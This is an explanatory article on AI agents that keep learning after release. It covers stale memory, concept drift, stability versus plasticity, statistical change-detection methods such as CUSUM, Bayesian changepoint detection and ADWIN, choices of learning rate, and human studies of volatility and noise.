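# AI agents that keep learning after release: adapting to changed conditions, and the risks

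## Frozen systems, learning systems and changing conditions

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour through experience it gathers after release. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not learn this way by default. A developer trains the network, fixes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and releases it. If the product also carries nothing over from one query to the next, it is a frozen system. Developers now use these models to build agents, which take actions such as running a search or editing a file. An agent may do the same job for months while prices, software and people's habits change. If it keeps learning, it can adapt to these changes, but it can also mistake a few unlucky days for a trend or lose abilities it had. After enough updates, it may no longer behave like the version its developer tested.

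In one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after three queries earns 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The database has quirks that no model could know beforehand. Its column names are cryptic, and Electronics prices are in whole cents while the other two product groups use dollars. After question 20, the database migrates to a new layout. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which reuses the task, describes the migration as unannounced. One table is renamed and loses some of its rows, and a new table takes over its role. Year and month columns are added to replace a date column, which remains but loses 30% of its values. Electronics products gain a second price column with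 updated prices, alongside the old one.

A frozen model starts each question without anything learned from earlier ones. It needs two or three queries to find the Electronics reviews at question 8, and needs them again at question 30. The migration does it little harm because it has nothing to unlearn, though it now finds two price columns and has to pick one.

An agent that keeps notes does better for a while. By question 8, its notes record which table holds the Electronics reviews and which column marks a verified purchase, so it needs only one query. At question 21, some of the notes are wrong. If a query names a table that no longer exists, the database returns an error, which gives the agent a reason to look again. But the old queries on the price and date columns still run without an error. The price query returns a believable number that is out of date, and a count by date comes out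 too low. These notes are stale memory, meaning facts that were right when the agent wrote them but no longer are.

An agent that retrained its weights on the first 20 questions would store the database layout in those weights, as it does French grammar, so it could not correct an outdated layout by deleting a line of text. It would need to train again on examples from after the migration, and that training might disrupt knowledge it still needs, such as the conventions for Office Products. Asawa and colleagues did not test an agent of this kind, so these predictions rest on reasoning alone.

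### Regimes, noise and drift

A regime is a period in which the rules that generate an agent's observations and rewards stay the same. Noise is variation in outcomes under the same rules, and a regime change is a lasting change in the rules. A poker task in the same benchmark illustrates the difference. The agent plays 120 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em against a scripted opponent that never acts at random. The opponent calls every bet for the first 20 hands, then starts a new regime at hand 21 by betting aggressively. Within the first 20 hands, results vary only because of the cards and the agent's own choices, so a losing streak there is noise. The agent has difficulty detecting the change because it sees only cards and chips, and a loss at hand 22 looks much like a loss at hand 19.

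Calling a change "lasting" involves a judgement about time. A database that goes down for ten minutes stops behaving as usual, but nobody would want an agent to rewrite its notes because of such a short outage.

An environment whose rules change over time is non-stationary. The migration is a sudden change, because the rules switch between questions 20 and 21. In a gradual change, old and new overlap, as when a shop's customers move to different products over a year, and there may be no single day on which the old knowledge becomes wrong. The migrated database contains something similar, because one of its new columns has values for only 70% of the rows, and an agent that relies on that column alone will miscount. Earlier conditions can also return. In the poker task, the opponent that calls every bet comes back at hand 51 and the aggressive one at hand 96, so an agent that discarded what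 it knew about them has to learn it again.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) uses an older machine learning term, "concept drift", for a change over time in the relation between the input data and the target, the thing to predict. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct outputs. Their joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. If P(X) changes, users ask different questions, with fewer about office supplies and more about electronics. If P(Y | X) changes, the same question has a new correct answer, as happens when users ask for the average Electronics price after question 20.

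IEEE's *Concept drift* uses "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs alone and claims that only a change in P(Y | X), called real concept drift, "actually harms predictive performance". That claim is too strong, because a change in the inputs can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95% of office questions right and 60% of electronics questions. If the mix goes from 90:10 to 10:90, its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 63.5%, even though the correct answer to each question hasn't changed. The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. This model needs practice on electronics and has nothing to unlearn, whereas after a change in P(Y | X), some of what a model learned is false.

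An agent can also see change where there is none. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent lists the transmitters on a radio band over 90 scans. Five channels dominate the first 30 scans, and by the last 30 all 13 are active. The correct list contains the same 13 channels throughout, because silent transmitters still count. An agent that interpreted silence as a change in the rules and removed channels from its list would score worse than one that kept every channel it had found.

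### Where the learning is stored

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe frozen and learning systems with the same notation. A session is one conversation, and a turn is one exchange within it. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z<sub>s,t</sub>, which includes everything that experience can change: earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. Given an input x, the system draws its output from the distribution p(· | z<sub>s,t</sub>, x), where the dot stands for any output it could produce. An update mechanism then computes the next state from the current state, the input, the output and any feedback.

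A frozen system has the same state at every turn of every session, so z<sub>s,t</sub> = z<sub>0,0</sub>. The same question therefore gets the same spread of answers in March and in November, whoever asks it. Tests before release depend on this consistency. For systems that lack it, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to track behaviour throughout the system's use. In a learning system, the state z can change while the input x stays the same. For example, "How many verified purchases are there in Electronics?" is the same x at question 8 and at question 28, but an agent that keeps notes is in a different state the second time.

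Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning systems into three levels, according to which part of z experience can change.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A bare model that answers isolated queries |
| In-context (CL1) | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Any chatbot conversation; one long session with a coding agent |
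| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory; Anthropic's "agent skills" |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights | Across sessions | Cursor's coding models, with a reservation |

In-context learning is "lasting" only in a loose sense, since it vanishes with the session. But one session can hold all 40 database questions, and for that long it works as a memory. Most products combine levels. ChatGPT learns within a conversation and also keeps a store for each user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how that store has grown. In April 2024 it was a list of facts, which the model mostly added to when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported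 a much improved version on 4 June 2026. All of this is storage-based learning, which changes the store but not the weights.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, changes its models' weights after release. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described in March 2026 how it serves checkpoints (saved versions) of its Composer model directly to users, turns their interactions into reward signals, and ships an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor says this means it no longer has to simulate users, who are much harder to simulate than the computer. Its autocomplete model, Tab, learns from which suggestions users accept. Cursor says that rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

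It is debatable whether this is continual learning as Pacchiardi and colleagues define it. They focus on continuous, autonomous adaptation, so they exclude new versions that a provider releases, and each Cursor checkpoint is formally a new version. Yet users' experience drives the updates, and the weights may change between a user's morning and evening sessions. For anyone worried about drift, that probably matters more than who approves the release. "Parameter-based" is the better label, though Cursor pools the learning across users, whereas ChatGPT's memory belongs to one person.

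### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a system's ability to learn something new, and stability is its ability to keep what it learned earlier. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the classical continual learning problem in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data. After task k, the learner should do well on tasks 1 to k, although it can no longer access most of the data from the earlier ones. Training on task k changes weights that the earlier tasks rely on, and performance on those tasks can drop sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

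A model with a single weight w can show the trade-off between learning a new task and retaining an old one. Task 1 has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0, and task 2 has the loss (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. A learner that has finished task 1 and then trains on task 2 alone ends at w = 1, with a loss of 0 on the new task and 1 on the old. If a penalty λw² is added for moving away from the old solution, the learner minimises (w − 1)² + λw² and ends at w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 it stops halfway and has a loss of 0.25 on each task. With λ = 9 it moves only to w = 0.1 and has a loss of 0.01 on the old task and 0.81 on the new one. Hou and colleagues describe a family of methods that penalise changes to important weights in this way. Real networks have billions of weights, and often some setting serves both tasks, so the conflict is milder than in this example but does not disappear.

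The classical goal includes every past task forever, which makes sense when old tasks come back. After a regime change that never reverses, the loss on task 1 no longer matters, so the best λ is zero and the system should forget. In the poker task, the old opponents return, so remembering helps. The database falls in between because the migration makes some facts false and leaves many others true, and no single λ can protect the true facts without also protecting the false ones.

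Written notes can help an agent adapt to changed conditions, up to a point. In an example from *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), an agent files each fact about a database under the version in which it observed the fact, so new facts need not overwrite old ones. It also stores a more general rule, which is to inspect the layout before retrying an old procedure if a query that used to work fails after a layout change. This rule remains useful after a migration makes the facts obsolete. But the rule applies only when a query fails, so it doesn't help with a query to the old price column, which still runs without an error.

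Asawa and colleagues measure stability and plasticity separately, both from an agent's gain, which is its score with its history minus its score without it. Gain on the first item after a change counts towards stability, since the agent has only old knowledge to use, and gain on later items counts towards plasticity. In the database task, only question 21 of each run counts towards stability, because question 1 has no history behind it, so the evidence on any single system's stability is thin.

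### The price of staying frozen

Leaving a system as it was on release day also has drawbacks, though a developer might prefer to do so given the risks of learning. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, performed best on the database task. It earned 22.1 of a possible 40 points with its history, and 8.2 when Asawa and colleagues ran each question separately. The gap covers the whole run, so it mostly reflects having to rediscover the same facts 40 times and is weak evidence about the effect of the migration itself.

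ChatGPT's first memory system could add facts but did not update old ones when conditions changed. OpenAI acknowledges that these entries tended to become incorrect over time. In its example, a user who once mentioned being in Singapore is back home in California and asks for takeaway that is still open tonight. ChatGPT answers as if the user were still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends restaurants there. The newer system is supposed to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Mistakes from outdated memories become more likely the longer an agent holds a job, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announces agents that "take on ongoing responsibilities" on a platform with 1.2 billion weekly users.

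*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses maintenance data from Bosch that cover 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while older ones stayed in use, and the machines generate too much data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and online learning. Since those methods also adapt to new data, the figure is largely the cost of adapting badly. Bosch could hardly have relied on a model frozen after the first year, because it would have had no data on later configurations.

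## Telling a regime change from noise

Suppose an agent uses a script to collect prices from a website, and the script works 90% of the time. Then it fails three times in a row. The website may have changed its layout, lowering the script's success rate to 60%, or the agent may have had bad luck.

Three straight failures have a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001 at the old failure rate and 0.4³ = 0.064 at the new one, so they are 64 times as likely after a change. A change can still be unlikely, because changes are rare. If the odds were 1 to 500 that the tool had changed just before these three runs, the failures raise them to 64 to 500, a probability of about 11%. A tool that still works 90% of the time fails three times in a row about once every 1,100 runs, so a busy agent will see this regularly.

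The answer also depends on what kind of change the agent is considering. If the tool might have broken completely, each failure multiplies the odds by 10 rather than 4, so the same three failures make a breakdown twice as likely as not. An agent should therefore suspect a total failure sooner than a partial decline.

### The CUSUM test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to add up such evidence run by run, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). Each outcome x adds its log-likelihood ratio to a score S, which can't fall below zero:

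S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + ln[P<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) / P<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)])

In the example, a failure adds ln(0.4/0.1) = ln 4, or 1.386, and a success subtracts 0.405 because ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405. The agent declares a change when the score reaches a threshold. The floor at zero matters because nobody knows when a change might begin. Without it, a tool that had worked well for a year would build up a large negative score, and failures from a new fault would first have to cancel it. With the floor, the score always equals the evidence for a change counted from whichever starting point makes that evidence strongest.

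With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.908, false alarms are at least 1,000 runs apart on average. While the tool still works at its old rate, the likelihood ratio calculated from any fixed starting run has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how the statistician Gary Lorden used this bound to guarantee the 1,000-run average for a test that can start at any run.

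At a 90% success rate, the score loses 0.226 per run on average and stays near zero most of the time. At 60%, it gains an average of 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311 per run, so it takes about 6.908/0.311 ≈ 22 runs on average to reach the threshold, with a standard deviation of roughly 13 runs. Five straight failures set off the alarm even from a score of zero, since 4⁵ = 1,024.

These figures assume that each run succeeds or fails independently. A ten-minute outage violates that assumption because it can cause five failures in a row without any lasting change. An agent can reduce the problem by spacing out its retries or by counting a burst of failures as one.

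CUSUM is a good choice when the normal success rate is known and the goal is to detect a particular drop from it. The agent also needs to store only one number per tool.

### The limit on detection speed

Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe the basic trade-off: a "trigger-happy" detector raises too many false alarms, and a cautious one is slow to notice real changes. How good the trade-off can be depends on how different the two regimes look to an observer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this as the average evidence that one observation from the new regime provides against the old one. As a formula, it is

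D(new‖old) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P<sub>new</sub>(x) ln[P<sub>new</sub>(x) / P<sub>old</sub>(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two regimes is zero only if their data follow the same distribution. For the drop from 90% to 60%, it is 0.311, which is the average amount each observation after the drop adds to the CUSUM score.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms have to be rare. If false alarms must be at least γ runs apart on average, no rule can have an average delay much below ln γ / D under the least favourable history before the change. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ.

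Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay when the change is large. Making them ten times rarer raises the delay from about 22 runs to 30. To keep false alarms at least 1,000 rounds apart across 100 tools, an agent needs a threshold of about ln 100,000 for each tool, which means a delay of about 37 runs.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If the success rate drops only to 85%, a failure adds 0.405 and a success subtracts 0.057. The divergence is 0.0122, and detection takes about 565 runs. This drop is a sixth as large as the drop to 60% but takes about 25 times as long to detect, because for small changes the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. The smaller drop also causes more extra failures before the agent detects it. A loss of 5 percentage points over 565 runs causes about 28, compared with about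 7 over the 22 runs needed to detect the drop to 60%.

The figure of 565 also depends on the agent having designed its test for a drop to 85%. If the test were designed for a drop to 60%, its score would fall by an average of 0.137 points per run at an 85% success rate, so it would raise the alarm only by chance. The score tends to rise only if the success rate falls below about 77%.

An agent that doesn't know the new rate can estimate it from the data. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use a generalised likelihood ratio test, which tries every way of splitting the history into "before" and "after". For a split after run k of n, the score is

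k · D(before‖all) + (n − k) · D(after‖all)

where the divergences compare the observed success rate in each part with the rate over the whole history. Suppose the tool succeeds in 12 of its latest 20 runs. With both rates known, these runs provide 6.2 points of evidence. If the agent has to estimate both rates and has only 30 earlier runs, 27 of them successful, the score is 3.1. With 300 earlier runs at the same rate it is 5.6. Not knowing the rates is thus a serious handicap early on and a small one later, although the threshold must also be somewhat higher because the test tries so many splits.

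### Keeping a probability for every starting date

CUSUM gives an alarm or no alarm. For some decisions an agent would rather have a probability, for instance to judge whether it's worth spending an hour rewriting the tool. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate one by tracking the run length r, which is the number of observations since the last change. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them after each outcome:

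1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new outcome was, given only the data since that supposed change.
2. Multiply the old probability of each run length by this number and by 1 − H, and move the result to r + 1. H is the hazard rate, the chance of a change at each step.
3. Multiply the same products by H instead of 1 − H, and add them up to get the probability of r = 0, a change just now.
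4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

If changes come every λ steps on average and are equally likely at any time, H = 1/λ. The table applies the method to the tool with λ = 500, assuming for simplicity that any change brings the success rate to 60%. The table starts after a long run of successes.

| Outcome | CUSUM score | Probability that the tool has changed |
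|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.4% |
| Failure | 1.39 | 2% |
| Failure | 2.77 | 9% |
| Failure | 4.16 | 30% |
| Success | 3.75 | 22% |
| Success | 3.35 | 16% |
| Failure | 4.73 | 44% |
| Failure | 6.12 | 76% |
| Failure | 7.51 | 93% |

After three failures, the probability that the tool has changed is now 30% instead of 11%, so it still probably hasn't. The probability is higher because it now includes changes a little earlier or between the failures, as well as a change just before them. The agent can also use this probability without deciding whether the tool has changed. After the third failure, it should expect the next run to succeed about 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% of the time.

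In the full method, the agent doesn't need to know the new rate. For each possible run length, it counts successes and failures and estimates a rate from them, starting from a prior belief about which rates are plausible. Adams and MacKay tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, measurements from an oil well, and a century of British coal-mining disasters. In the oil well data, the detected changes closely matched visible jumps. Nobody knows the true date of every change in such data, so these examples illustrate the method but don't test its accuracy.

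The method is preferable when the agent has a reasonable idea of how often things change and can use a probability. It takes more computation than CUSUM because the list of run lengths grows with every observation, but Adams and MacKay keep the average computation per step roughly constant by dropping run lengths with negligible probability. A more serious limitation is that it assumes each new regime is unrelated to the previous ones, so in the poker task the agent would have to relearn each opponent that returns.

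### Adaptive windows

Both methods need a model of the outcomes. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs only outcomes that stay within known limits, such as 0 for a failure and 1 for a success. The agent keeps a window of recent outcomes and adds each new one. It then checks every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

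ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)]

where n = n₀ + n₁, it drops the oldest outcomes until no cut fails the check. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step.

With δ = 0.001 and 300 earlier runs at 90%, ADWIN needs about 108 runs at 60% before the difference of 0.3 exceeds ε, while CUSUM needs 22. Their false-alarm guarantees aren't identical, but most of the gap arises because ADWIN's limit has to hold for any bounded outcomes with any averages.

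ADWIN makes more sense when change is gradual and there is no single date to find. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves an error bound for drift of any shape, as long as the true average moves by at most b per step. With high probability, the window's average differs from the current true average by at most 3bN plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, for any N up to the window's length. The best N balances the two terms. If the success rate slides by 0.1 percentage points per run, the best N is about 100 runs, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the error is on the order of 10 percentage points. An agent's learning rate also affects how much weight it gives recent outcomes over older ones.

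Real streams of rewards are messier than these examples. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents, a speaker that knows which landmark is the goal and a listener that must move to it. After 20,000 of 40,000 episodes, they changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for the reward. They compared three detectors that all test whether recent values follow a different distribution from earlier ones. Each figure below is an average over three training runs with the colour change.

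| Signal given to the test | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 4,178 (one run in three; the others missed it) | 0.3 |
| Smoothed rewards | 52 | 300 |
| Variability of smoothed rewards | 262 | 8 |

The delay of 52 episodes is weak evidence that the detector responded to the change, because it raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67. The first alarm after the change would probably have come about as soon without it. The detector based on variability raised an alarm only about every 2,400 episodes, so its delay of 262 is better evidence that it detected the change, though three training runs are very few. Smoothing probably caused many of the false alarms, because neighbouring averages share most of their data and the test treats them as independent. The agents were also still learning, which changes their rewards even when the environment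 stays the same.

### Changes that watching cannot reveal

Suppose CUSUM has raised an alarm and the agent has switched to a backup tool that works 80% of the time. A week later, somebody repairs the original tool and its success rate returns to 90%. The agent no longer runs that tool, so its data are the same whether or not the tool has been repaired. Lorden's formula divides by the divergence between those two cases, which is zero, so the detection delay is infinite at any threshold. The agent will keep using the worse tool unless it tries the original again.

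Researchers study this problem with bandits, tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Standard bandit algorithms keep trying options that look inferior, but less and less often. In the example, the most efficient ones would run the abandoned tool only about seven times between the 10,000th and the 20,000th run. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) notes that such exploration cannot quickly detect changes in "infrequently visited" options.

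The remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent tries every option on a schedule, even when it expects a worse result. If it probes the original tool on every 20th run, each success adds 0.405 to a score for "repaired" and each failure subtracts 1.386. After the repair, the score rises by 0.226 per probe on average, so it reaches the threshold of ln 1000 in about 31 probes, or 610 runs. That threshold limits false alarms to one per 1,000 probes, or 20,000 runs, on average, which may be stricter than the agent needs. Lowering the threshold to ln 50 shortens the delay to about 350 runs, and false alarms are still at least 1,000 runs apart on average.

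While the original tool is still faulty, these probes cause about one extra failure per 100 runs. Never noticing the repair would cause about ten. Probing is therefore worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be if repairs almost never happened or if a failed run deleted somebody's files.

An agent can sometimes use fewer probes. If all options change at once, as when several tools depend on one website, watching the one in use can be enough. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes a proposal to drop forced exploration in that case. Gerogiannis and colleagues probe only a small set of options, chosen so that any change large enough to detect shows up in at least one of them. They combine this schedule with a detector and an ordinary bandit algorithm, which restarts from scratch after each alarm. In their experiments, the combination beat existing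 methods in nine kinds of bandit problem.

Detecting change is harder in tasks with several steps because the agent has to reach a situation before it can test anything there. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) set aside occasional episodes in which the agent acts at random, and use the results only to look for changes. This method can't detect a change in a situation that these episodes never reach. They also calculated that MASTER, an earlier method that infers change from rewards falling below what theory guarantees in a stable environment, would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could signal a change, so in practice it would never detect one.

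In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study an extreme case they call dormant drift. For example, a robot may have a weakened joint that its current way of walking hardly uses. Formally, a change is dormant if the healthy and the damaged robot would produce exactly the same distribution of observations under the current behaviour, so passive data contain no information about it. The damage matters only when the robot gets a task that needs the joint, and by then it may have little time to adjust.

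The agent has to look for damage before it knows the next task, and it can make only a few test movements. Each one exercises a single joint or other mechanism. The agent compares the response with what its model predicts for a healthy mechanism and for a damaged one, then updates its probabilities for where the fault is. It next picks the test it expects to reduce risk the most relative to the resources the test uses. Once it has roughly estimated how much strength a mechanism has lost, it adjusts its movements to compensate. It also estimates a minimum performance for each possible task and uses a safe fallback if that minimum is too low.

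Nguyen and Huynh compared this method with seven others on six simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it detected 75% of the faults, while the best alternative detected 33.5% and random testing 8.5%. On the simulated humanoid, however, it detected only 16.5%, fewer than several of the alternatives, and on another walking robot it came slightly behind the best methods. In a separate comparison, the detection rate rose from 20% with two tests to 48% with four.

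This method also has trouble with mild faults. In simulations of a walker and a racing car, it did no better than a simpler method when the damaged part kept 70% of its strength, because the response to a test was hard to tell from noise. Probing makes a zero divergence positive, but it may still be small. The performance estimates were not very reliable either. In tests with degrees of damage missing from the calibration data, performance fell below the supposed minimum at a rate of 27%, even though the agent chose the fallback 64% of the time.

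Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one mechanism changes and that the agent has a list of mechanisms with a test for each. A software agent rarely has such a list, but it can sometimes run a quick general check. In the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*, the old price query doesn't reveal the second price column, but a query that lists the tables and columns would. Each query lowers the score by 1/15 of a point, so checking before every fifth question would lower it by at most about half a point out of 40.

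## Choosing how fast to adapt

An agent that operates in changing conditions needs a rule for how much weight to give old experience. It can gradually reduce the weight of older outcomes as new ones arrive, or it can keep everything until a detector such as CUSUM signals a change, then discard the old data and start learning again.

A running average forgets steadily. After each run of the price-collecting tool, the agent moves its estimate m of the success rate part of the way towards the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

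m ← m + α(o − m)

The step size α sets how fast the estimate adapts. When the tool works 90% of the time, a single outcome has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.09 · α/(2 − α)). If the true rate suddenly jumps, a fraction (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> of the gap between the estimate and the new rate remains after n runs.

| Step size | Typical error at a constant 90% | Runs to cover 90% of a jump | Plain average with the same error |
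|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 22 | Last 19 runs |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 229 | Last 199 runs |

With a step of 0.1, the estimate for a healthy tool will fairly often dip below 80%, and an agent with an 80% backup would then switch unnecessarily. With a step of 0.01 this almost never happens, but the estimate takes hundreds of runs to catch up with a real drop. A sliding window, which is a plain average over the last N runs, has the same trade-off.

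### Forgetting steadily or restarting

An agent that restarts after an alarm takes a plain average of everything it has observed since then. Its step is 1 on the first run, 1/2 on the second and 1/n on the nth, so it learns quickly at first and more slowly later.

Suppose the tool's success rate drops from 90% to 60%, and we add up the squared errors in the agent's estimate of that rate until the next change. If the agent takes 40 runs to detect the drop, a little longer than CUSUM needs when given both rates, the delay adds about 40 × 0.3² = 3.6. Learning the new rate from scratch adds 1.6 if that rate lasts 500 runs and 2.2 if it lasts 5,000, for totals of 5.2 and 5.8, excluding false alarms. Steady forgetting, with the best step size for each case, gives a lower total over 500 runs (3.3, with a step size of 0.027) but a higher one over 5,000 (10.4, with a step size of 0.0087).

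Steady forgetting is better when changes are frequent, and restarting is better when they are rare. The running average has some error on every run because it keeps forgetting old data in case conditions change, and its total error grows with the square root of the time between changes. The restarting agent's error comes mainly once per change, and its total grows only with the logarithm of that time.

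Restarting has a weakness when there are several changes, because a missed change contaminates the data an agent uses to detect the next one (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026, *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*). If the tool runs 100 times with a 90% success rate and 100 times with a 70% success rate, and the agent misses the drop, its average is 80%. A later rise from 70% to 80% then looks like no change when the agent compares new runs with that average.

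Gafni and colleagues argue that making a detector sensitive enough to catch every change is a mistake. If a rate drops from 90% to 85% for 100 runs, ignoring the drop adds at most 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the agent's squared error. Restarting and learning the new rate from scratch would add about 0.66, even with instant detection. Their algorithm uses a threshold that rises slowly with the time since the last restart, so it reacts to large shifts and ignores small or brief ones. For tracking an average, they prove that its total squared error grows at most in proportion to (S + 1) log T, for S changes in T rounds, and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

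### The best step for gradual drift

If the success rate drifts a little on every run, there is no date to restart from, and the best fixed step depends on how the drift compares with the noise. The standard answer comes from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, use it as their starting point. Let v be the variance of the drift per step, s the variance of the noise, and w the variance of the agent's current belief. Each new outcome then leads to two calculations:

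1. The step size is α = (w + v)/(w + v + s), the agent's uncertainty as a share of the total.
2. The new uncertainty is (1 − α)(w + v), because the outcome has taught the agent something.

If v and s stay constant, the uncertainty settles at a level where each outcome removes as much of it as the drift adds. Write L = v/s and p = (w + v)/s. At that level p² = Lp + L, so

p = (L + √(L² + 4L))/2 and α = p/(p + 1)

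This α is the steady-state Kalman gain. It is about 0.095 for L = 0.01 and 0.62 for L = 1. When L is small, the gain is close to √L, so quadrupling the drift variance roughly doubles the best step.

An agent can also use the formula in reverse, to find the amount of drift for which a given step is best. A step of 0.1 is best when L = α²/(1 − α) = 0.011. For the tool, this means the success rate drifts by about 3 percentage points from one run to the next, which is a lot. A step of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.3 points per run. The formula assumes unlimited drift and known variances, so it is only an approximation for a success rate.

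### Volatility and noise

In research on human learning, volatility is the speed at which the underlying quantity changes. An agent should take larger steps when volatility increases and smaller ones when noise increases. But both make outcomes harder to predict, so an agent that looks only at the size of its errors can't tell which has increased.

Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, built a task around this problem. An invisible bird drops bags of coins, and the player moves a bucket to where the next bag should land. The bird's own movement is the volatility, and the wind that blows the bags off course is the noise. The Kalman formula gives these best steps for the four conditions:

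| | Noise variance 16 | Noise variance 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Drift variance 49 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Suppose the wind picks up, raising the noise variance from 16 to 64, while the bird keeps drifting with a variance of 4. The best step falls from 0.39 to 0.22. A learner that treats the noise variance as fixed at 16 attributes the extra variation to the bird, so it estimates a drift variance of 100 and raises its step to 0.88. Its typical error about the bird's position is then 7.1 units, instead of the 3.8 it would get with the best step. A learner that treats the drift variance as fixed can make the opposite mistake. If the drift variance rises from 4 to 49 while the noise variance stays at 16, this learner lowers its step to 0.27, when it should have doubled it to 0.79.

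An agent can use the order of outcomes to tell volatility from noise. A gust of wind (noise) moves one bag, and the next tends to land near the bird again, but when the bird itself moves (volatility), all later bags shift too. Volatility therefore makes successive outcomes more alike, and noise makes them less alike. An agent needs a fairly long record to measure this, and the volatility or the noise may change again while it collects one.

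### How people adjust

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the two phases in reverse order. Recent outcomes influenced people's choices more when the odds kept switching, and their average learning rates came close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner.

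The experiment changed only the volatility, so it can't show whether people distinguish volatility from noise. The effect may also depend on the analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* re-examined it with models that estimate a learning rate for every trial and found no significant difference between the stable and volatile phases. The unequal number of trials in the two phases may be part of the reason.

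The bird task varies both volatility and noise. On average, the 223 people who did it used larger steps when volatility was high and smaller ones when noise was high, but about 30% of them adjusted in the wrong direction for noise and 35% for volatility. Most also learned faster than the ideal, especially when the bird moved little. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) repeated the task with 2,532 people and found the same average pattern. By strict criteria, 349 people treated noise as change and 315 treated change as noise.

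Pulcu and Browning got a less favourable result in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*. Their 70 participants learned faster when volatility rose but didn't consistently slow down when noise rose. When volatility was low, extra noise even made them learn faster. A model with only coarse estimates of both quantities reproduced this behaviour, which suggests that people try to allow for noise but often mistake it for change. The instructions for the bird task describe the bird and the wind as separate causes, which may have made them easier to tell apart. People can evidently separate volatility from noise to some extent, but not well enough to be a standard for artificial agents.

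### Guarantees for agents that choose

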